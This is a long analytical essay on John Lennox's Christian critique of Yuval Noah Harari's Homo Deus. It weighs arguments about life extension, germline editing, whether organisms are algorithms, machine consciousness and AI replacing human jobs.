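# John Lennox's critique of Yuval Noah Harari's Homo Deus

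## What Homo Deus forecasts and why Lennox answered it

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* is a popular book about what human beings may attempt in the twenty-first century and how the attempt may affect them. Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first published it in Hebrew in 2015 as *Hisṭoryah shel ha-maḥar*, "The History of Tomorrow", and Harvill Secker published the English edition in September 2016. The Latin title means "man the god", and Harari uses it for the upgraded human who may one day succeed *Homo sapiens*. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician who argues publicly for the truth of Christianity, has been answering Harari in books and interviews since 2020. Only some of his objections depend on Christian premises.

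### The old agenda and the new one

In his opening chapter, *The New Human Agenda*, Harari argues that famine, plague and war were humanity's main worries for thousands of years, and that in the last few decades people have turned all three into manageable problems. His evidence is mostly a comparison of death tolls. Famine killed about 2.8 million French people, 15 per cent of the population, between 1692 and 1694. In 2010 famine and malnutrition killed about 1 million people worldwide, while obesity killed 3 million. Smallpox infected 15 million people as late as 1967 and nobody in 2014. Violence caused roughly 15 per cent of deaths in ancient agricultural societies and causes about 1 per cent now. In 2012 suicide killed more people (800,000) than war and crime together (620,000).

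Harari calls famine, plague and war "manageable", which is a weaker claim than "solved". He expects them to go on killing millions in the coming decades, and he allows that an unknown strain of flu could sweep the globe. He argues that people now respond to such disasters by setting up an inquiry and looking for the official who failed, whereas their ancestors prayed. So the Covid-19 pandemic, which came after the book, does not refute him by itself, though it does show how much misery a "manageable" problem can cause.

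Harari thinks that success makes people want more, and that as starvation, disease and violence decline, they will turn to "immortality, happiness and divinity".

He derives the first of these from values that most of his readers already hold. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to life and sets no age at which that right ends. Doctors treat each death as a technical failure, such as a heart muscle that lacked oxygen or a mutation that set cancer cells growing. A profession that has beaten tuberculosis and cancer has no reason to stop before Alzheimer's, and if old age and death are only a collection of such problems, solving them one at a time amounts to an attack on death. This can begin without anyone aiming to live for ever, though some people do have that aim. In 2013 Google launched a company called Calico with the stated mission "to solve death". Harari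 calls the people who might result "a-mortal" rather than immortal, since a bomb or a truck could still kill them, and he regards hopes of eternal youth in this century as premature.

Average real income in Japan rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet the Japanese were about as satisfied in the 1990s as they had been in the 1950s. Harari says happiness is hard to increase because expectations rise as conditions improve and because the body's chemistry determines how people feel. If he is right, more wealth will not bring lasting happiness, and anyone who wants it will have to change that chemistry.

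In an extract from the book that the news site Quartz ran, Harari reasons that the control needed to remove death and pain from the body would probably be enough to redesign it in nearly any way people liked, which would make divinity a small further step. He uses "gods" in a more modest sense than theology does. In the Noema interview *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, he explained that he means beings with abilities that people have always thought divine, in particular the ability to create life.

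The Quartz extract gives three routes to this condition:

- Biological engineering rewrites the genetic code, rewires the brain and alters the body's chemistry. Fairly small changes separated *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, from *Homo sapiens*, who makes spaceships, and Harari asks what a few more might do.
- Cyborg engineering joins the body to non-organic devices. His example is a doctor who operates in Tokyo, in Chicago and on a space station without leaving her office in Stockholm.
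- The engineering of non-organic beings dispenses with the organic brain and puts intelligent software in its place. This is the AI route, and the one that he calls bolder than the others.

Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should take human beings beyond their present biological limits, and all three routes are transhumanist projects.

### Organisms as algorithms

Upgrades of this kind might reach only a few people. Harari's account of what happens to everyone else rests on a claim about what an organism is. An algorithm, in his sense, is a set of steps for calculating and deciding. Hesketh, in *A Big History of the Future*, a critical review of the book, relates Harari's own illustration: a vending machine that drops a tea bag into a cup, pours on boiling water and adds milk and sugar is running an algorithm, and the man who presses the button and drinks the tea is, for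 Harari, an algorithm as well. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, another extract from the book, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Every organism, human beings included, is a collection of organic algorithms that natural selection has shaped over millions of years.
2. The material of a calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
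3. There is therefore no task that we have reason to reserve for organic algorithms for ever. Non-organic ones may come to match or beat them at any of it.

This fits most easily with materialism, the view that everything real, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Harari thinks, for instance, that art comes from organic algorithms that recognise mathematical patterns, not from a soul, so he sees no reason why a computer could not master it.

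Harari's conclusion is only about tasks. He writes of "highly intelligent non-conscious algorithms" and claims that machines can solve problems as well as people do without experiencing anything, though he has doubts about how well anyone understands consciousness. The title of one of his chapters, "The Great Decoupling", refers to this separation of intelligence from consciousness. When only conscious beings could drive a taxi or read an X-ray, employers had to hire conscious beings to do those tasks. Harari thinks this is ceasing to be true.

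Harari's frequent example of medical diagnosis shows how the steps fit together. A family doctor hears the symptoms, looks at the test results, compares them with patterns she has learned, names a disease and recommends a treatment. Described like that, her work is an algorithm, and a computer with far more cases to compare can run it too. The computer does not have to care about the patient or match the doctor at anything else. Harari points out that a cardiologist, like a taxi driver, works in a much narrower niche than an ancient hunter-gatherer did, and a machine need only outperform her within that niche.

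In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, titled *Homo Deus* like his book, Harari (2017) compared the future of medicine with the recent past of armies. The best armies once needed millions of ordinary soldiers and now rely on small professional forces with drones and cyber weapons. Medicine might likewise keep a few researchers at work on new cancer treatments and leave most diagnosis to AI. This could benefit patients. Harari told Noema that a villager in Colombia would soon have a smartphone AI doctor better than the human doctors who then treated the president of the United States.

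If machines come to outperform people in most occupations, the result will be what Harari calls the useless class, people who are not merely unemployed but unemployable. He cites a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk within twenty years, but his argument does not depend on that figure. The usual objection is that mechanisation has always created new jobs to replace the old. Harari agrees that it has, but denies that it must continue to do so. New jobs help only if people do them better than machines, and in 2017 he already doubted that this would be true of programming. Retraining may also be harder than it was. A farm labourer who moved to a car factory, and later to a supermarket till, went from one low-skill job to another, whereas a fifty-year-old cashier who has to become a software engineer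 must learn a highly skilled one.

Harari thinks people's political value has depended on their economic value. In the Carnegie talk he observed that even Hitler and Stalin built schools and hospitals for the masses, because they needed soldiers and workers. A state that no longer needs the masses for these roles loses that incentive. This argument does not depend on superhumans. If superhumans arrive and only the rich can afford to join them, the gap between rich and poor becomes a difference in biological ability, which would be very difficult to close.

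### From humanism to dataism

Harari's last step is about authority. He says people in medieval Europe settled questions by consulting the Bible or a priest to learn what God wanted. The creed he calls humanism then made human feelings and free choices the highest authority, so voters decide who governs and customers decide what a good car is. Dataism is his name for an emerging creed that treats the flow of information as the supreme value. A dataist judges everything, including human beings, by what it contributes to data processing.

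The change Harari has in mind can happen without anyone preaching it. A driver trusts her instinct, ignores Google Maps and ends up in a traffic jam, so next time she follows the app. For this to happen, an algorithm only has to be better than the average person. Harari expects people who learn to trust algorithms when driving to also rely on them when deciding what to study, whom to marry and how to vote.

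Harari thinks this shift has already begun in medicine. In his *Financial Times* essay *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) cites Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation, as an example of how the most important medical decisions now depend more on computer calculations than on whether the patient feels ill, or even on what her doctor predicts. The next stage would be sensors inside the body that report the first cancer cell, with computers taking over the doctor's work and much of the patient's say in treatment. He expects most people to give up their privacy for this monitoring.

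The book draws much of its force from an irony. People pursue long life and happiness because they hold human life and feelings sacred, but the tools they build for this purpose may leave those feelings with no special authority. It is less clear how firmly Harari predicts all this. At the end of the Carnegie talk he called his scenarios possibilities rather than forecasts, but in the discussion afterward he said he would stand behind the prediction that AI will fundamentally change the job market. He also told Noema that he was not calling dataism good.

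### Lennox and his three books

Lennox is emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and an emeritus fellow in mathematics and the philosophy of science at Green Templeton College. Outside mathematics, he is best known for debating atheists such as Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and Peter Singer. Eternity News' 2020 interview *Hi John. Will artificial intelligence replace humanity by 2084?* notes that he admits at the start of his first book on AI that he is no expert in it. This is a reason to be cautious about his technical predictions, but less of a reason to doubt his objections to Harari's philosophy.

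Lennox came to the subject through the Bible. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled being invited to open a conference of Christian leaders in London with a talk on what Genesis teaches about human beings. (In the Eternity News version, a London church approached him and he at first declined.) That teaching centres on the image of God, the doctrine of Genesis 1 that humans resemble God in a way that gives them special worth. The organisers wanted to set it beside claims that technology would soon change what a human being is. Lennox also had an older interest from two books by C. S. Lewis, *The Abolition of Man* and *That Hideous Strength*, in which he found an early warning about tampering with the germ line. Germline modifications are genetic changes that pass to later generations, while somatic changes affect only the person treated.

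In the C.S. Lewis Institute's 2022 *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, Lennox called Harari's work "one of the major reasons" he had written his own book. Harari uses *Homo Deus* to describe humans who acquire godlike powers. Lennox translated it there, and in a 2020 interview with Christianity Today, as "the man who is God", which is what Christians believe about Jesus. He told Eternity News that he became convinced the book was worth writing when he thought that the transhumanists had come too late, because a superintelligent human already existed. Much of their programme looked to him like a shadow of the Christian message.

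Lennox also insists on distinguishing narrow AI, which does one task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do everything human intelligence does. Harari's argument tends to blur this distinction. In 2022 Lennox called AGI largely speculative. His usual example of narrow AI is a system that compares a patient's lung X-ray with a million labelled images and names the likely disease, often more reliably, he says, than the local hospital would. He therefore accepts the first step in Harari's argument, that a machine can outperform a doctor at such a task, but he disagrees with Harari about what this implies about the doctor.

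The first of Lennox's three books is *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, which Zondervan published in July 2020. The title plays on George Orwell's *1984* and was suggested by the Oxford chemist Peter Atkins, an atheist. Lennox builds the discussion around Harari's *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus* and Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. "Homo Deus" appears in two chapter titles and "the Man Who is God" in a third (Lennox 2020). But Lennox often turns to other subjects, and a reviewer for The Gospel Coalition found that the book focuses mainly on the philosophical grounding of ethics and the image of God.

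The second, *2084 and the AI Revolution*, is an expanded edition published in November 2024. It has 384 pages, which Lennox says is twice the size of the original, and covers ChatGPT, virtual reality and regulation. A reviewer at Cedarville University (2026) describes it as primarily a counterpoint to Harari. The reviewer had read three of Harari's books the summer before, which may have influenced this view. The publisher's description lists a much wider range of subjects and does not name Harari.

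Lennox's *God, AI and the End of History*, published in July 2025, is a 608-page commentary on the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Bible. Its title has misled people about its subject. Lennox explained in the 2026 interview that his publishers liked the passages on technology and wanted the cover to reflect them, and that his latest book on AI is still the 2024 edition of *2084*. In its description of the commentary, the publisher asks whether artificial intelligences might become "the Future's False Gods" but does not mention Harari.

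## Defeating death and upgrading humans

Lennox tells people who hope to abolish death through technology that they are "too late", and he means it literally. In the C.S. Lewis Institute interview he argued roughly as follows:

1. Jesus died and then rose bodily from the dead.
2. This is evidence that God has the power to raise the dead.
3. God promises to raise everyone who repents and trusts Christ, and to give them life without end.
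4. A solution to death therefore exists already, and the transhumanists are looking for something that God has offered for twenty centuries.

If the first step is false, the argument fails. The third step also needs separate support. One resurrection might show that God can raise people, but the belief that he will raise others rests on trusting the New Testament's account of his promises. An atheist would have to accept a miracle and a good deal of doctrine before the conclusion followed.

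Lennox and Harari also mean different things by a "solution" to death. Harari is writing about people who do not want to die, and a reader commenting on Costi's review of *2084*, *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that to experience resurrection "you have to die first". That is a fair point, though Lennox's solution covers people who die in accidents, which Harari's cannot. In *The Last Days of Death*, an extract from *Homo Deus* published by Open Magazine, Harari suspects that his "a-mortal" people, who could still die this way, would be the most anxious in history because they would have so much to lose.

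### A past event and a forecast

In *John Lennox*, a 2020 Mind Matters podcast interview, Lennox said that Christianity offers strong evidence for resurrection, whereas science fiction about AGI has no evidence behind it.

People can be more confident about a past event than about a future one, so the comparison has some meaning. But the case for the resurrection is mostly ancient testimony, and the effect of testimony depends on how likely a reader thought the event was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If, for illustration, the testimony is a thousand times more probable if Jesus rose than if he did not, a reader who started at odds of 1 to 10 ends at 100 to 1 in favour, while one who started at 1 to 1,000,000 ends at 1 to 1,000 and still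 does not believe it. The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, whom Costi cites, considers the resurrection "virtually certain" as history, but someone who thinks there is no God can read the same texts and reasonably disagree.

The claims that Jesus rose from the dead and that medicine can end ageing could both be true or both be false, so weak evidence for life extension does not support the resurrection. A like-for-like comparison would compare the forecast that God will raise the dead with the forecast that medicine will end ageing.

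The evidence for the medical forecast is thin, and Harari knew this when he wrote the book. He says that "a couple of geeks in a lab" can overcome death, but later in the same extract he calls hopes of eternal youth this century "premature" and warns that whoever takes them too seriously will be bitterly disappointed. Life expectancy doubled in the last century mainly because fewer people died young, and in his view modern medicine has not lengthened the natural human lifespan "by a single year". Curing cancer, diabetes and the other major killers would let almost everyone live to ninety. Reaching 150 would require doctors to re-engineer the body's basic processes, and he doubts that they will manage it by 2100.

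Demographers have since given him a good deal of support. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they found that gains in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere. In Hong Kong, whose people live longest, they expected 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. The American figures were 3.1 and 1.3 per cent. The study's abstract, quoted in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024), concludes that radical life extension this century is implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed".

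*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) follows people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between the cohorts of 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For those born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, and no cohort was forecast to reach an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy. This is close to Harari's own explanation. Doubling the forecast fall in death rates raised Switzerland's gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier 0.52.

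Slower gains in life expectancy need not mean that people have reached a biological limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. Average yearly gains fell from about 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 days in 2018–2019. But in the regions where people already lived longest, the gains shrank much less, from about three months a year to two and a half for men. The overall slowdown was closely associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, many of which ordinary medicine and public health may still be able to prevent.

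All these forecasts leave out a treatment for ageing itself, which is what the transhumanists are counting on. One candidate entered human trials only in June 2026, when Life Biosciences treated the first person with a therapy that switches on three genes to make old cells behave like young ones (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The patient has glaucoma, and the aim is to regenerate the optic nerve. The company's chief scientist said it was not attempting "whole-body rejuvenation" for now, and other researchers worry that the method could turn some cells cancerous. The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026) reports that by October three participants had tolerated the first dose level well and showed early signs of an effect on vision. These results do not show that the therapy lengthens anyone's life.

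Lennox is right that nobody has good evidence for a technical end to death. But this is a poor objection to Harari, who also doubts that death will be defeated this century and mainly predicts what people will attempt. Harari expects them to keep trying despite repeated failures, because researchers will learn from each failure, investors will fund the next attempt, and most people are afraid to die. He compares scientists who promise immortality to the boy who cried wolf, and notes that in the story the wolf eventually comes.

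In *2084*, quoted in a favourable review by Luckraft (2020), Lennox writes that if Christian teaching is true, the race to conquer death will prove "ultimately futile". A futile race can still absorb billions of dollars and give some people thirty extra years. In a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on Edge, Harari said that the very rich had begun to think they might not have to die, and that this looks terrible from the viewpoint of the poor. In *Homo Deus* he expects the struggle to move from laboratories to parliaments, courts and streets. A Christian who accepts Lennox's whole argument will still need a view on who should get life-extending treatments.

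### The parody argument

Lennox also thinks the transhumanist programme is a parody of Christian teaching. Both promise endless life, lasting happiness and a transformed body, with a superhuman at the centre. But in Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, he contrasts humans reaching up to God by their own efforts with God coming down and becoming human. His model for the upward attempt is the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11. He had already connected Babel with *Homo Deus* in a podcast excerpted by Mind Matters (2019).

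Lennox finds a clue in the word "transhuman", which he traces to an English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, in a passage where, he says, Dante imagines his own resurrection. The passage supports this reading less clearly than he suggests, because it comes from the first canto, where Dante gazes at Beatrice and compares the change in himself to that of Glaucus, a fisherman in Greek myth who ate a herb and became a sea god.

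The two programmes are alike, but that does not show which is the copy. In Harari's account, heaven is the imitation. He thinks fear of death drives much of human art, politics and religion, and he calls dreams of paradise a poor substitute for what people really want, which is not to die. Only someone who knows the Christian programme and takes it to be the original will see the other as a parody, so this argument will mostly persuade people who are already Christians.

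Lennox's critique exposes a weakness in Harari's history. Harari writes that Christianity saw death as a "vital and positive part of the world" and asks readers to imagine the religion without it. Yet Paul, in his first letter to the Corinthians, calls death the last enemy that God will destroy. Lennox and the transhumanists both want to end death but disagree about who can do it.

### Longer lives and human wrongdoing

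Another of Lennox's objections relies much less on theology. He told Bible Gateway that the transhumanist project is "doomed to failure as it has no solution to human sin". Lennox defines sin as rebellion against God, but the argument also works if sin means only cruelty, greed and dishonesty. Technology helps people do what they want without making them want better things, and Lennox told Eternity News that technological progress "is not the same as moral progress".

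Greater intelligence would not obviously help. Costi supports Lennox with David Hume's "sensible knave", a person who wants everyone else to keep the moral rules but breaks them himself whenever he would benefit. A more intelligent knave would be better at judging when to break them. Harari himself writes that if people lived to 150, Stalin would still have been ruling in Moscow in 2016, aged 138, and he asks whether readers would mind another ninety years of Putin.

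Lennox has a good argument against anyone who expects longer lives to bring about a paradise. But "doomed to failure" is too strong. Penicillin cures infections without making people morally better, and nobody considers it a failure. Likewise, a therapy that slowed ageing would succeed if people aged more slowly, whatever they did with the extra time.

An enthusiast might answer that character is partly biological too, and that drugs or gene edits could one day make people kinder. Someone would then have to decide what counts as kinder, and for whom.

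### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis raised that question in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. A generation that could determine its descendants' character would have more power than any before it and would leave them correspondingly less. Progress would end with a few hundred planners ruling billions of people not yet born.

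Lewis was concerned with education and propaganda as well as heredity. He feared planners who had stopped believing in any moral standard above their own wishes and so had only impulse to guide them. He found such a standard in Greek, Chinese and Hindu writings as well as Christian ones, and a secular reader can accept most of the argument. The unborn cannot consent to what they will inherit, and they could not easily undo it.

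Lennox also adopts the claim that the redesigned people would be artefacts. He told Reese in a Christianity Today interview that they would be "subhuman", because someone other than God had helped to specify them. This claim is much harder to defend without Christian premises, and it is doubtful even with them. Parents already influence what their children are like by choosing a partner, and some choose among embryos. If a doctor changed one letter of an embryo's DNA, the resulting child would think, suffer and love like any other, and a Christian could still say that the child bears the image of God.

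### Where Lennox draws the line

Lennox accepts some forms of enhancement. He likes to cite his own glasses as an example, and he also approves of hearing aids, artificial limbs and medicines that correct chemical imbalances in the brain. When Mind Matters asked him where transhumanism begins, he replied, "where the line is, I'm not sure", but he was more confident that germline modification crosses it.

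Lennox uses two tests without separating them: whether a change repairs a defect or improves on a healthy body, and whether later generations will inherit it. An improvement need not be heritable, as with a memory implant for a healthy adult, and a repair can be, as with a cure that is passed on to descendants.

The choice between the tests matters a great deal in a case from 2025. A baby boy was born with CPS1 deficiency, a disease in which the liver lacks an enzyme it needs to clear ammonia from the blood. The 2026 review *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* reports that about one person in 1.3 million has the disease. Another 2026 review, *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, estimates that half of those who fall ill as newborns die in early infancy. The disease is recessive, so the boy had inherited a faulty copy of the gene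 from each parent. A single wrong letter in his father's copy made cells stop building the enzyme too soon.

His doctors had a treatment made for him alone. Tiny fat particles carried a molecular editor into his body to correct that letter, along with a guide to direct it to the right spot. He received infusions at about seven and eight months old. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, also a 2026 review, reports that he could then eat more protein, needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering drug and got through viral infections without a crisis. He had no serious side effects, though doctors will have to monitor him for years.

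This was a somatic edit, and it passes both of Lennox's tests. It does not protect the boy's children, because patients who have such treatments can still pass on their mutations, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*. Each of his children will inherit one of his two faulty copies of the gene, but their risk of disease is small. If one person in 1.3 million has the disease and couples form at random, about one copy of the gene in 1,140 is faulty, so a child he has with an unrelated partner would have roughly a 1 in 1,140 chance of the disease.

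Now suppose doctors had corrected the same letter when he was an embryo. If the edit reached every cell, he would never have fallen ill. He would pass the corrected copy to about half his children and his mother's faulty copy to the rest, and the risk to each child would drop to about 1 in 2,280. Any accidental damage elsewhere in his DNA could also pass to his descendants. His parents could more safely have had a clinic test their embryos and chosen one without the disease, since on average three in four embryos from two carriers do not have it.

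Following Lennox's line is therefore sensible for this disease, but the reasons are medical, and they would be weaker for a couple who both had the disease and could not produce a healthy embryo. The two edits are equally acceptable by the repair test, and the boy was too young to consent to either. Lewis's fear hardly applies to the embryo edit, which would have given the boy a working version of a gene that most people already have.

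The choice may soon be real. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have tried base editing, the technique used on the infant, in human embryos. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

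### The case for enhancement

Supporters of enhancement can point to that boy, who was born with a disease that kills about half of the newborns who have it, and argue that leaving genes alone is also a decision that affects people who never agreed to it. They can add that the line between repair and improvement is already blurred, since a vaccine gives a healthy child resistance she would not otherwise have. On this view, Lewis's worry about power would justify limiting heritable edits to changes that almost anyone would want and keeping them under public control, but not banning them permanently.

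The 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* answers the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who had written that he hoped to die at 75 because he thought the years afterwards were mostly decline. It cites research into the biology of that decline. Silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, and researchers have extended life in other animals by clearing out worn-out cells. Olshansky himself wants more of this work. He compares treating the diseases of old age one by one to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer people live. A therapy that slowed ageing might hold back many of these diseases at once.

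The 2024 paper *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* makes a secular objection that Lennox could use. It argues that nobody has lived without ageing, so nobody can know that such a life would be better, and it is not rational to devote great effort to producing it. The paper also rejects the opposite certainty, that mortality is a blessing. Its objection is weaker against people who never set out to be ageless. Harari told Abbany (2016), in *Homo Deus, immortality and the infinite market*, that he expects immortality, if it comes, to come in increments. A woman of eighty who is offered ten more healthy years can judge that offer by the years she has already had.

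## Whether humans are algorithms that machines can replace

Harari bases his forecast for people who are not upgraded on his claim that organisms are algorithms. If they are, he sees no task that machines could not take over. Lennox rejects the claim because he thinks the mind is not physical. But most of his arguments are about whether a machine could be conscious, and a machine could take someone's job without being conscious.

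### Information, minds and brains

In CrossExamined's *2084 with Dr. John Lennox* (2020), Lennox reasons roughly as follows:

1. Information usually has a material carrier but is not itself material.
2. Consciousness and intelligence suggest that human beings also have a non-material side.
3. Nobody can build something immaterial out of matter.
4. Nobody will therefore build a machine that is really conscious or intelligent.

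The first step is true in the sense that a song is not identical with any of its physical copies, since the same song can be on a vinyl record, a phone or a sheet of paper. But Harari makes the same point about the abacus, and it is his reason for thinking that silicon can take over from cells. Materialists can accept it too, as long as the song depends wholly on there being some physical copy.

The third step conflicts with Lennox's own example. If information is immaterial, then engineers already build material machines that store, copy and produce something immaterial. Lennox therefore needs a separate reason to think that matter cannot produce consciousness.

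According to Costi, Lennox also concludes that the information in living things points to the mind of God. Lennox connects this with the opening of John's Gospel, "In the beginning was the Word". He could be right about this and Harari could still be right about brains, because God could have designed entirely physical creatures. The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks human beings are such creatures.

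Lennox told Reese that "the brain is physical, the mind is not". He asked CrossExamined to imagine that he dropped dead on the spot, and said that nobody knows what would have gone or what would have to be added to bring him back. However, biologists know a good deal about what changes at death. The heart stops, so the brain cells get no oxygen, stop signalling and begin to break down. A watch weighs the same after it stops, yet nobody infers that something immaterial has left it. This leaves open the harder question of why a living brain feels anything at all.

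Alcohol, strokes and anaesthetics all alter or stop experience, which is good evidence that the mind depends on the brain. Lennox could reply that the brain is the mind's instrument, and that a pianist plays badly on a damaged piano. But if so, we would expect patients under general anaesthetic to stay awake and be unable to act, and they do not usually report this afterwards.

### What nobody knows about consciousness

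Lennox told CrossExamined that "nobody has the faintest idea what consciousness is", and that he would stay extremely sceptical of conscious robots until someone explained consciousness and how to reproduce it. Harari largely agrees that consciousness is not understood. At a Hebrew University conference, covered in ISRAEL21c's *Could robots replace psychologists, politicians and poets?*, he said that nobody knows how billions of firing neurons become pain, fear or love. He added that there had been "zero development in computer consciousness". Public Discourse (2018) notes that *Homo Deus* ends by asking whether organisms are really just algorithms.

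If nobody knows what consciousness is, nobody knows that silicon cannot have it. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast, and engineers might likewise make a conscious machine without a theory of consciousness, though they would have trouble telling whether they had done it. In a 2023 lecture on *2084*, Lennox quotes a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write that they are not equipped to make programs conscious or to determine whether they had succeeded.

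That is a reason for caution about Lennox's own unqualified claims. In Christian Today's *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI*, he says that machines "have no consciousness" and do not understand "the redness of red". Philosophers call such felt experiences qualia, and *Review of John C. Lennox's Book 2084 and the AI Revolution* (Gollmer, 2026) reports Lennox's view that algorithms cannot embody them. A full description of an algorithm never mentions how anything feels, but neither would a full cell-by-cell description of a brain, and brains do feel things.

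### Critics of Harari's science

Some critics who do not argue from Christianity also think Harari claims too much. David Berlinski, reviewing the book in Inference (2018), denies that biologists have shown emotions to be "biochemical algorithms". Berlinski is an agnostic but also a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. He argues that the claim is false if "algorithm" has a precise meaning and pointless if it does not. He also argues that an algorithm can be moved between machines and can exist without ever running, whereas nobody can feel someone else's stubbed toe and an emotion must be felt to exist.

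Harari could answer that an emotion is an algorithm while it is running. Two computers can run the same program as two separate processes, just as two people can each have a sore toe.

Berlinski makes another point that is harder to answer. Harari says that animals, which have feelings, are collections of algorithms, and that computers run better and better algorithms but feel nothing. Either feelings come from something other than algorithms, or they come from algorithms that no computer yet runs, or the material running the algorithm matters. Harari does not settle which, and the last possibility would damage his comparison with the abacus.

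*Are we algorithms?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that calling feelings algorithms "lacks scientific precision", though it accepts that neuroscientists study how the brain processes information. Prospect (2016) said that Harari exaggerated the philosophical significance of recent discoveries. These criticisms weaken his account of what a person is much more than his forecast about jobs, which requires only that machines produce results as good as a person's.

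### Darwin's doubt

Lennox also argues that atheism undermines itself, because it gives people no reason to trust the minds they use to do science. He cites a letter of 1881 in which Charles Darwin told William Graham of a "horrid doubt" about whether convictions that developed from the minds of lower animals are trustworthy. The Daily Declaration's *Why Atheism and Science Don't Mix (But God and Science Do)* quotes this part of the 2024 edition and supplies the steps from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga:

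1. Nobody designed the human mind, and natural selection alone shaped it.
2. Selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive, whatever the animal believes.
3. A false belief can produce useful behaviour. A man who thinks a tiger is a witch after his soul will run away just as fast.
4. Anyone who accepts all this has reason to doubt every belief he holds, including his belief in unguided evolution.

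Plantinga has calculated that if each of 1,000 independent beliefs had an even chance of being true, the probability that at least three-quarters of them were true would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

The quoted passages attack atheism and do not name Harari, though in the 2020 edition Darwin's letter appears in the notes to the chapter that discusses Harari on intelligence and consciousness. When the CrossExamined host asked Lennox to explain how naturalism undercuts reason, he talked about Harari and unconscious machines instead. The argument would still apply to Harari, because he believes that natural selection shaped every human algorithm.

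The usual reply is that false beliefs get animals killed. A contributor to *Darwinian Doubt* (2021), an online philosophy discussion, says that an organism has to be correct about reality to survive. The man who takes the tiger for a witch escapes once, but to keep escaping he must also recognise her tracks, know that she hunts deer and know that she is harmless when dead. By then most of what he believes about the witch is true of the tiger, and he has only the name wrong. His beliefs depend on one another, and they are much more likely to be true than false.

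This argument works well for beliefs about tigers but less well for beliefs about quantum mechanics or the existence of God, since being right about those did not help anyone's ancestors survive. A materialist can reply that people extended their ordinary abilities by measuring things and checking one another's work. The Daily Declaration objects that nobody can trust a thermometer from a factory whose thermometers are all faulty. But a believer who trusts reason because God made it has also used reason to reach that conclusion, so believers face this difficulty too.

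In an extract from his book that Mind Matters News' *Oxford Mathematician* (2020) covers, Lennox also quotes the physicist John Polkinghorne, who says that events in the brain "are neither right nor wrong. They simply happen". But ink marks on a page also simply exist, and the sentence they form can still be false. Materialists do need to explain how neurons can be about anything, but Polkinghorne's remark does not show that they cannot.

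The notes to Lennox's chapter also cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel is an atheist who finds the materialist account of evolution hard to believe, so this kind of doubt does not require Christian premises or necessarily lead to Christianity. According to a critical review in *Inference*, his *Mind and Cosmos* contains little concrete engagement with Darwinism.

### The argument from a conscious God

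One of Lennox's arguments against conscious machines is theological. In Solas' *Genesis, Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Humanity*, an authorised extract from *2084*, he claims that God is a spirit and is both conscious and intelligent, and concludes that consciousness does not need matter. He calls this "another reason to think" that humans will never make a conscious material machine.

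The conclusion does not follow, even for someone who believes in God. Even if mind can exist without matter, matter may also be able to produce it, just as matches can light a fire although people can light one without them. Lennox also believes that God joined consciousness to material bodies when he made human beings, so his own view allows for a conscious material being.

Lennox could add the premise that only God can give anything a mind. Engineers then couldn't create a mind unaided, but God could still give one to a machine they built. Alan Turing made this reply in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He compared building such machines to having children, since in both cases people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

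### Intelligence without experience

Lennox accepts much of what Harari says about separating intelligence from consciousness. In the Solas extract, he imagines taking a taxi from Oxford station. A human driver needs to be conscious, but a driverless car needs only a system that can find the route, with "no need for a conscious driver at any stage". He expects that his next heart surgeon may also be a robot without consciousness.

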